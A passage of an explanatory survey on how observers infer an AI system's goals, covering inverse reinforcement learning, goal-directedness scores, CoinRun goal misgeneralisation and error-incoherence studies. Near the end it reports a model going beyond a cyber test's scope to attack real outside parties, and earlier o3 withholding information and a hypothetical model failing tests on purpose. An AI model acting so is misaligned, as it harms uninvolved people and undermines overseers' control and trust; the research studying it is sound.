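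The tests used simulated agents on random 14-by-14 grids. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version that chose with random noise. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner could collect using the inferred rewards. The last two columns of the table are for agents that planned perfectly.

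| What the observer assumes | Reward collected, all agents | Reward collected, perfect planners | Moves predicted, perfect planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner is close to optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Only that the planner stays the same | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

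The observer in the last row predicted moves on new grids best but learned almost nothing about the rewards. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing among these methods when the aim is to find the goal.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Replacing the network with an exact planning procedure helps only when the procedure's assumptions about the agent are nearly right. It raised the reward collected to 98.1% when agents planned perfectly, but the reward fell to 8.7% when the same agents chose with random noise. The exact procedure averaged 71.9% over all agents, less than either successful learning method.

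Both successful methods depend on a normative assumption. One assumes that the observer already knows some of the agent's goals, and the other that the agent is fairly good at pursuing its goals, as we usually assume of adults doing familiar things. It is also a strong assumption that the agent plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb suited to each.

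### Goals written as programs

All these methods start with a short list of goals or a number for each place. People often have goals that need a longer description, such as putting the utensils in a pot, upright, in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents such a goal as a short computer program. Given a scene, the program lists what the robot must achieve, in what order and under which constraints. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes programs from one to three demonstrations. A planner scores the programs, and the model uses the scores to revise them.

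The scoring applies noisy rationality twice, to the demonstrator's choice of strategy and to how they carry it out. The planner also works out strategies the demonstrator could have used but didn't, because a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct route was available. A goal with an extra constraint scores higher when the behaviour would be surprising without that constraint. Suppose only one in twenty efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout. If the demonstrator keeps it upright, that favours keeping it upright being part of the goal by 20 to 1.

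On four long tasks with a real robot arm, the system found the correct program for three of the tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. It planned the right behaviour for new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the 57% fell to 10%. These figures exclude physical failures, most of which happened because the arm missed or dropped objects.

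Infinitely many programs fit any demonstration, so the result depends heavily on which ones the vision-language model proposes. Zandonati and colleagues use the model to supply common sense about what people are likely to want. Its assumptions, learned from human writing and pictures, serve the same purpose as Lewis's charity about desires.

### Choosing environments that reveal the planner

An observer can also choose where to watch. Suppose the robot looks either two or four steps ahead, and we know it values one prize at 3 and another at 10. If both prizes are within two steps of the junction, it will take the larger one in either case, and we won't learn how far ahead it looks. If the smaller prize is two steps to the left and the larger is four steps to the right, a left turn means it looks two steps ahead and a right turn means it looks four.

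Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, published in July, turn this into a calculation. They rank environments by expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)]

Here ξ is the environment, θ is the set of planning limits, and D is the behaviour the observer will see. H measures uncertainty, and E is the average over the behaviour that the model predicts. In the junction example, the expected gain is 0 bits in the first arrangement and 1 bit in the second, which is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

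They tested this on a task in which an agent pays to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then chooses a path through it. Each agent looked one, two or three steps ahead. In the smallest tree their behaviour was indistinguishable, so an observer could only guess how far ahead each one looked. With five runs in a five-level binary tree, an observer using exact calculation identified all three. When the agents also differed in how many rewards they could remember, the observer identified all six combinations of foresight and memory in a four-level tree, though the five-level tree had the higher expected gain.

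One of their findings needs caution because the smallest tree provided no information. For agents that looked one step ahead and remembered two rewards, this tree led to the right answer every time, which Dubey and colleagues take as a sign that simple strategies are easy to identify in small environments. But over all six combinations, it led to the right answer exactly one time in six, and an observer who always gave the same answer would do equally well.

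The agents were all simulations of the assumed planner, and the observer knew how much they valued each reward. The calculation averages only over agents in the assumed family, so it can't show that a real agent belongs to that family. Suppose the robot at the junction looks four steps ahead but turns left because it dislikes the right-hand road. An observer who considers only search depth will wrongly conclude, with certainty, that it looks two steps ahead, and the calculation will still count this as a full bit of information.

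Another environment can expose this error. If we swap the prizes, a robot that looks two steps ahead should turn right, to the smaller prize, but this one turns left again. Neither search depth accounts for both turns, so the observer has to reject the family, but the two turns aren't enough to determine what should replace it. The robot may dislike the right-hand road, or its steering may pull to the left, and both explanations can predict a left turn at every junction we build. Well-chosen environments can help the observer select a member of a family and sometimes rule out the whole family. But when two families predict the same behaviour everywhere, preferring one requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

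What an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour in an environment also depends on the mistakes the agent is assumed to make. *Human irrationality* describes a situation in which a rational agent would move away from a hole whichever of two rewards was larger. An optimistic agent would risk the hole to get the larger reward, so an observer who knows the agent is optimistic can tell which reward it values more.

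### Agents unlike humans

Even toddlers don't apply their assumptions to everything that moves. In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed some 18-month-olds a mechanical device whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off, tracing the same path as the adult's hands. These children were less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than children who had watched a person.

The evidence about robots that look more like people is mixed. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a 2024 review, reports that infants as young as six and a half months could identify a humanoid robot's goals. But 12-month-olds who followed a robot's gaze didn't expect an object to appear where it was looking, though they would with a person. Toddlers were more likely to treat a robot's gaze as meaningful if it spoke or if they had seen it interacting with adults. These cues may show whether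 a thing resembles a person, but they are little evidence of how it plans.

Limited search is probably the assumption that transfers best, because every physical agent has limited time and computing power. The details transfer less well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model needs an estimate of distance to guide its search, and when the agents in the word puzzle used a cruder estimate than the observer assumed, the observer's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Part of that fall came from the agents behaving more randomly, but an observer facing an unfamiliar machine would also have to guess which estimate the machine uses.

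Assumptions about confused goals are harder to carry over from people to machines. People mix up words with similar spellings, while a machine might mix up any things it represents similarly, such as two bakeries with the same postcode. An observer who looked only for human confusions would conclude that a delivery to the wrong bakery was intended.

The assumption that an agent is close to optimal is reasonable for tasks it has practised or was designed to do well. It is weaker in new circumstances, where a machine may fail in ways that no competent person would.

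The principle of humanity and Lewis's charity about desires transfer worst to artificial agents. Under both, the interpreter considers what we would believe or want in the agent's place, but a delivery robot's situation may have no human equivalent. If training has given the robot the goal of reaching green doors, an interpreter guided by ordinary human wants will think first of bread, customers and opening hours, and may never consider the colour of the door.

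## Measuring how far an AI system pursues a goal

An interpreter who can't guess what goals an unfamiliar machine might have can still measure how well its behaviour serves a goal that somebody has proposed. AI researchers call this goal-directedness, though they define it in different ways. Every such measure compares the machine with something that pursues the goal well, so it needs a standard of good planning. The same behaviour can get a low score under one standard and full marks under another.

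### What perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that people might mean by a trained system's objective. Some systems search internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly by some criterion, called the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise or, more formally, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from that behaviour.

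Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, and its behavioural objective might give 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else, like the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is neither interesting nor useful to know. They expect a system that searches to have a more meaningful one, because its choices tend to push the world in a consistent direction.

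Even "perfect" inference requires an assumption about planning, because an observer couldn't learn how well the system plans even from unlimited data. The delivery robot that searches only two steps ahead turns left, towards the nearer prize, even if its mesa-objective favours the more distant one on the right. An observer who assumes that the robot plans perfectly will infer a behavioural objective that favours the prize on the left.

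Hubinger and colleagues say that the mesa-objective determines the behavioural objective, but this holds only if the system's search is good and its predictions are right. They also don't say what a perfect method for inferring goals would do when several reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call an agent goal-directed with respect to a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it optimises that function.

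To avoid assuming that only perfect planners have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that an agent could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. When the agent can see its whole situation, this turns out to be a form of noisy rationality, with a different β for each level. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(decision) − log(1/n) ) ]

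MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π_β(decision) is the probability that a noisily rational agent with this utility function would make the decision, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. Subtracting log(1/n) gives a score of 0 to an agent that chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid and sees a piece of cheese, which is equally often to its left and to its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A noisily rational mouse would do the same if β were 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then

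0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

For a coin toss it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than behaving randomly. If the first mouse goes towards the cheese on eight of ten trips, its moves are about seven times as probable for a noisily rational mouse with this β as for one that tosses a coin. If the second mouse goes towards the cheese on all ten, its moves are 1,024 times as probable for a mouse that always seeks the cheese as for one that tosses a coin.

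The best β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always running away is no more likely to be an accident than always approaching. They suggest adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. The robot that can't see the right-hand prize would then score −0.69 for the goal of getting the better prize, as if it were avoiding what is best by its own criterion.

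If the observer has no particular utility function in mind, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of them. If the class included functions that reward the agent's own actions, any agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score. They avoid this by letting the observer choose functions of other variables, such as where the agent ends up. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little, for the same reason. But if the observer leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

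One of their experiments shows that the goal with the highest score can be narrower than the agent's actual goal. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, they calculated the best way to reach a goal region of one to four squares. An agent that planned perfectly for a one-square region scored 37.8 on its actual reward. With four squares, the score was 18.9, because more ways of behaving did well. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the four-square agent's behaviour, and found one with a score of 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than its actual goal did.

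### Full use of the agent's own capabilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures largely reward skill. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Instead of a perfect planner, they compare a system with what it could achieve itself by making full use of its capabilities:

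GD = (actual result − random result) / (result of full capability − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. A system that uses all of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Towers of two random blocks average 15.0 cm. The model's towers average 16.6 cm, but would average 17.4 cm if it fully used its capabilities. Its score is (16.6 − 15.0) / (17.4 − 15.0), or 0.67. A second model that is worse at measuring blocks might average only 16.6 cm even when fully using its capabilities. If its towers did average 16.6 cm, it would score 1.

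The two measures also disagree about mice. Suppose that one mouse confuses left and right on one trip in five, however hard it tries, while the others can all go wherever they choose. The scores, with the same values for getting and missing the cheese, would be:

| Mouse | Trips towards the cheese | Prediction score (MacDermott and colleagues) | Capability score (Everitt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
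| Able, always approaches | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Able, usually approaches | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Confused, does its best | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Able, moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Able, always runs away | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

The able mouse that usually approaches and the confused mouse that does its best get the same prediction score. An observer could include the confusion in the model of the mouse, but only if they already knew about it. The capability score distinguishes the two mice if someone has measured how well each can tell left from right.

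This standard resembles bounded optimality, which compares an agent with the best program its machine could run. But nobody can list all the programs a language model might run, so Everitt and colleagues estimate the model's capabilities by testing it on parts of the task.

### The blocks tests

The tests take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single reading and 0.4 cm for the average of four.

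To find out how tall a tower the model would build if it used its full capability, the researchers ask it to work out the height of a single block and record how far off its answer is. A simulation then adds errors of this size to the true heights of all the blocks, picks the two that seem tallest, and records their tower's true height. It repeats this 10,000 times.

In a second task, the model has the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. This tests whether it will work through the alternatives. The subtasks are listing the possible arrangements, calculating the tower heights for each, and choosing the best arrangement. In a third task, the model must also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear. A fourth task combines the other three, so the model must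 also measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness (a score of 1), mainly in the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 that the data couldn't rule out full goal-directedness.

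All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built its towers without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's actual height.

Taking fewer measurements isn't always a failure. In another run, with four blocks, the same model measured the two tallest blocks four times each and the other two only once each. It built the tallest possible tower, and measuring the short blocks again would have been wasted effort. Skipping unnecessary measurements doesn't lower the score, because the score depends on the height of the towers, not on the number of measurements.

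A model might also do worse in the larger task because it handles long conversations badly. To check, the researchers led three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they organised the work themselves, so conversation length didn't fully explain the worse results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This suggests that the model had some unused ability, although even with encouragement it still fell well short of its estimated best.

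A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the study, argued that the test was already mostly saturated, with the best models scoring above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%, so it couldn't show whether later models were more goal-directed. The commenter also pointed out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole task.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the blocks tests on current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which tested five models in a simulated laboratory with a budget of 60 noisy measurements. At each step a model could test a new protein variant or repeat an earlier test, and at the end it had to name the best variant.

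On the main version of the task, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%, and often chose a winner it had measured only once. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, while Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 75% and 94%. Each of the five models chose worse variants on average than either script.

Those last three models kept repeating tests even when every reading was exact, so they weren't simply being careful. Karim and Keon found that the models repeated fewer tests when given a list of untried variants, which suggests that they were short of ideas. A similar study, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), found that models' stated intention to explore had little or no connection with how much information they gained, and attributes the failure to a lack of competence rather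 than intention. Neither study calculates a goal-directedness score, but both show that a model can take measurements badly for reasons other than half-hearted effort.

### A goal from the prompt and capability from subtasks

In the blocks tests, the prompt supplies the goal, and the score doesn't account for any other goal the model may have. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with such a goal might stop measuring early, accepting less precision in order to take fewer steps. It would then get a low score, even though it may be balancing the two goals as well as it can.

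The method also assumes that models try their best on the subtasks. Suppose the model that built 16.6 cm towers had been just as hasty when measuring a single block. Its measurement errors would have been larger, and the simulated towers might have averaged 16.6 cm instead of 17.4 cm, giving it a score of 1 even though its real towers were no better. A model that held back equally on the subtasks and the full task would therefore seem to be using its full capabilities.

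Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task. They argue that their results support this, since otherwise the models would have scored 1 or the length of the conversation would have explained the shortfall. But these results show only that models use their abilities better in the subtasks than in the full tasks, not that they use them fully in the subtasks.

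Another result suggests that some models don't put full effort into the subtask. The researchers treat the number of times a model measures the single block as a separate sign of goal-directedness, and find that it ranks the models in nearly the same order as the main score. If the less goal-directed models already put less effort into the subtask, the researchers have underestimated what those models can do and scored them too high on goal-directedness.

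Arghal and colleagues, who judged a model's moves against maps decoded from its activations, raise a more general problem. A model that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the capability to achieve it. The capability score addresses this only to the extent that we can measure capability independently of effort.

### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They first consider the mouse's maze without the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random is no different from searching for cheese as well as possible. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

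MacDermott and colleagues proved that an agent scores 0 for any utility function its decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese that isn't in the maze. The scores are equal only because none of the behaviours provides any evidence. The objection does show that a mouse searching every corner of the empty maze gets the same score as one that is asleep, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. To tell the two mice apart, an experimenter could put cheese in the maze on some days and see which one finds it.

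Two further examples are agents that can't affect whether their goal is met: a stone that wants cheese but can't move, and a mouse that falls into the same black hole whichever way it goes. The capability score is undefined for both, although Rajcic and Søgaard allow that it could in theory handle them because it estimates ability separately. Full use of either agent's capabilities achieves exactly what random behaviour does, so the score is 0 divided by 0. The same happens in the maze with no cheese. Declining to score the stone seems reasonable, but the capability score is more useful for agents with limited ability, like the confused mouse.

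Their objection about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, relief from hunger, or just something yellow. We can make each description more specific without limit, and many of them predict the same moves. The experiment with the four-square goal region shows that the choice of description affects scores. Everitt and colleagues avoid the question by writing the goal into the prompt. A score of 1 for building tall towers doesn't show whether the model's goal was to build tall towers, win approval, or follow instructions.

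The capability score doesn't solve the problem of several agents either. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on what each expects of the other. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This difficulty doesn't arise in the blocks tests, which involve only one agent.

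Researchers can sometimes design an experiment to tell whether an AI system fails at a task because it is unable to do it or because it isn't pursuing the goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a language model played a game in which each needed information that the others held. The models were told to maximise the group's total revenue, and sharing carried no penalty. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would. When a program answered all requests for information, they completed 95%. When the program instead made the requests and the models only had to answer them, they completed 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was able to play well but withheld information.

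However, automating one side can also change the task. In the ordinary game, groups of o3-mini answered 95% of requests and completed 50% as many tasks as perfect play would. When the program made the requests, they completed only 17% as many. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in each round, which may have been more than the models could handle, so unwillingness to share is not the only possible explanation for the low score.

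Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance, but this is far from showing that no method could.

They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a particular formal model, and isn't a property of the system alone. They accept that such scores can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. Two researchers who include the same outcomes, options and abilities will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse. If they include different ones, their scores may differ, but they can compare how well the goals they attribute to the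 mouse predict what it does next.

For example, researchers could replace the cheese with a yellow sponge. If the mouse runs to the sponge, "something yellow" predicts its behaviour better than "cheese" does. But the mouse may have mistaken the sponge for cheese, and neither score would show that.

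## Telling a wrong goal from a mistake when an AI system fails

When an AI system does something its developers didn't want, they have to work out whether it made a mistake or has a different goal, as an observer had to with the mouse and the sponge. Better information or more skill should help if it made a mistake, but more skill may make matters worse if its goal is wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers have looked at whether a failing system keeps its skills, whether it fails in the same way every time, and whether it behaves differently when told something different. Each of these tests depends on an assumption about what mistakes look like.

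### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, it still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They concluded that the agent had learned to move right rather than to collect coins. This was the first demonstration in a real system of goal misgeneralisation, the same kind of failure as the delivery robot going to the launderette's green door.

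The coin often lies on the agent's route, so the agent can pick it up without trying. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% would look like the score of an agent that tries to get the coin but often fails. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison. They worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agent ran past the coin less often than such an agent would, so it may not have been entirely indifferent to the coin.

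### Judging skill without choosing a goal

Calling the agent competent seems to assume a goal, because running right is a skill only for an agent that has some reason to go right. Langosco and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, in levels like those used in training. The coin was usually at the end of those levels, so an agent that got that far had succeeded whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. Staying alive also helps with almost any goal, just as working steering helps the delivery robot whichever shop it is going to. But this method still assumes that the agent's goal would take it to the end. An agent whose goal was to stand beside a certain kind of block would count as stuck even if it did so perfectly.

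In their formal definition, an observer compares two explanations of a path. Either it came from an agent with some reward function R, or it came from a "device", a fixed set of responses d that isn't aimed at anything. The definition doesn't identify a particular goal.

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R)

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d)

The system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the alternative. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, treating every accessible square as an equally likely goal. The probability that the paths came from an agent was 0.9999 when they led straight to where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 when they wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

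The researchers wrote programs to generate these paths and did not apply the formula to CoinRun. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The definition gave the right answers on the grid because the only mistake there was aimless wandering. A delivery robot with an error in its address book would drive efficiently to the wrong shop, and this formula, like Masters and Sardina's, would identify that shop as its goal. Checking whether an agent still acts skilfully can distinguish a wrong goal from a mistake only if mistakes make behaviour look aimless, and an error in a single stored fact usually doesn't.

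### Whether the agent recognised the coin

The CoinRun agent may have had the right goal but a false belief about where the coin was. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent may have gone there expecting to find it, without recognising the coin it passed. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere".

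The researchers looked for evidence inside the agent, which had two learned parts: an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. This was true even at the end, where the coin had always been during training, so an unfamiliar position can't fully explain the result. The agent may never have learned to tell a coin from its surroundings, since it never needed to. Neander's argument about the frog would then apply. If the agent's vision can't pick out coins, it is hard to say that the agent is after coins.

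The critic and the actor also disagreed. The researchers made the end wall permeable and found that the critic, the part of the agent that evaluates outcomes, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would say the goal was to reach the wall, while one who inferred it from the agent's behaviour would say the goal was to move right.

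More varied training largely removed the problem. Agents were much less likely to run past the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then collect them anywhere. These results don't show whether the original fault was a wrong goal or a mistake, because the extra levels could have given the agent a new goal or taught it to recognise coins.

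In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way to the gem. The agent had the wrong goal if its trainers wanted it to find lines, but it didn't fail at all if they wanted it to find yellow things.

An agent can also make mistakes while pursuing a wrong goal. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already held, which appear in a corner of the screen, and this would be a mistake even if its goal were to collect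 keys.

### Failing in the same way every time

If a system has a wrong goal, we might expect its failures to point in one direction, whereas slips should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

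error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. In the squared-error version of the measure, we write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences. A model that always answers B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0), which differs from the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), by 1 in two places, so the squared bias is 2. The variance and the error-incoherence are both 0.

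A model that guesses at random has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)², or 0.75. Each individual answer is at this same squared distance from the average, so the variance is also 0.75, and the error-incoherence is 0.5. The table adds two more cases.

| Answers when A is right | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
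| B, C or D at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Any of the four at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on logarithms, but report similar patterns with squared errors. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The tasks were science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs that had to pass a set of tests, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question.

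The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also tend to take more reasoning, so the researchers split the samples for each science question and software repair at the median length. The longer samples were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

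Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

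Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Consistent mistakes and varied means

That conclusion treats bias as a sign of a wrong goal, but a fixed flaw, such as the delivery robot's two-step search, can cause errors that are just as consistent. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date in every sample and score 0, but we wouldn't infer that its goal was to get the date wrong. On general-knowledge questions, false beliefs are much more likely than unintended goals to cause consistent errors.

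Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. Suppose a model's goal is to fail a test, and it picks at random among the three wrong options on each question. It achieves its goal every time, but its error-incoherence is 0.33, closer to the random guesser's 0.5 than to 0.

CoinRun is a more extreme case. If we record only whether the agent got the moved coin, and treat the levels as repetitions of one question, it succeeded 59% of the time and its error-incoherence is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The agent looks erratic by this measure, although it ran to the right in level after level. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating each question exactly, but an agent working in the real world rarely faces the same situation twice.

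The score also depends on how often the model is right. When all its wrong answers are the same, error-incoherence equals the proportion of right answers, as in the last row of the table. A larger model could therefore score higher on hard questions partly because it gets more of them right. Accuracy doesn't explain the effect of longer reasoning, since the longer and shorter samples were about equally accurate.

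Hägele and colleagues point out that bias can be defined only relative to a target, so when they removed the answer options from the questions about AI risk, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how wrong they were. They also note two kinds of departure: a model can depart from its training objective, and the objective can depart from what people intended. They believe the gap between objective and intention was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it could dominate where developers specify the objective badly. Their results are therefore weak evidence about goals that training itself rewards.

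### Changing what the system is told

An observer who suspects that an AI system has a false belief can try correcting that belief. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

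The most charitable explanation was that the model thought everyone it met was part of the exercise. In its notes, it called the people it was targeting "personas". According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute didn't yet know in August how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". The set-up may also have contributed, as Cyber Daily reported that the institute had misconfigured the task, leaving no apparent solution. The institute hadn't realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such conduct.

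The case for a false belief is stronger in the incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. Claude models gained access to outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In a study for the institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case from July with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach a real person. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the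 attack would affect real people. For each number of clarifications tested, they had Mythos 5 resume the task 25 times, for up to 50 turns each time.

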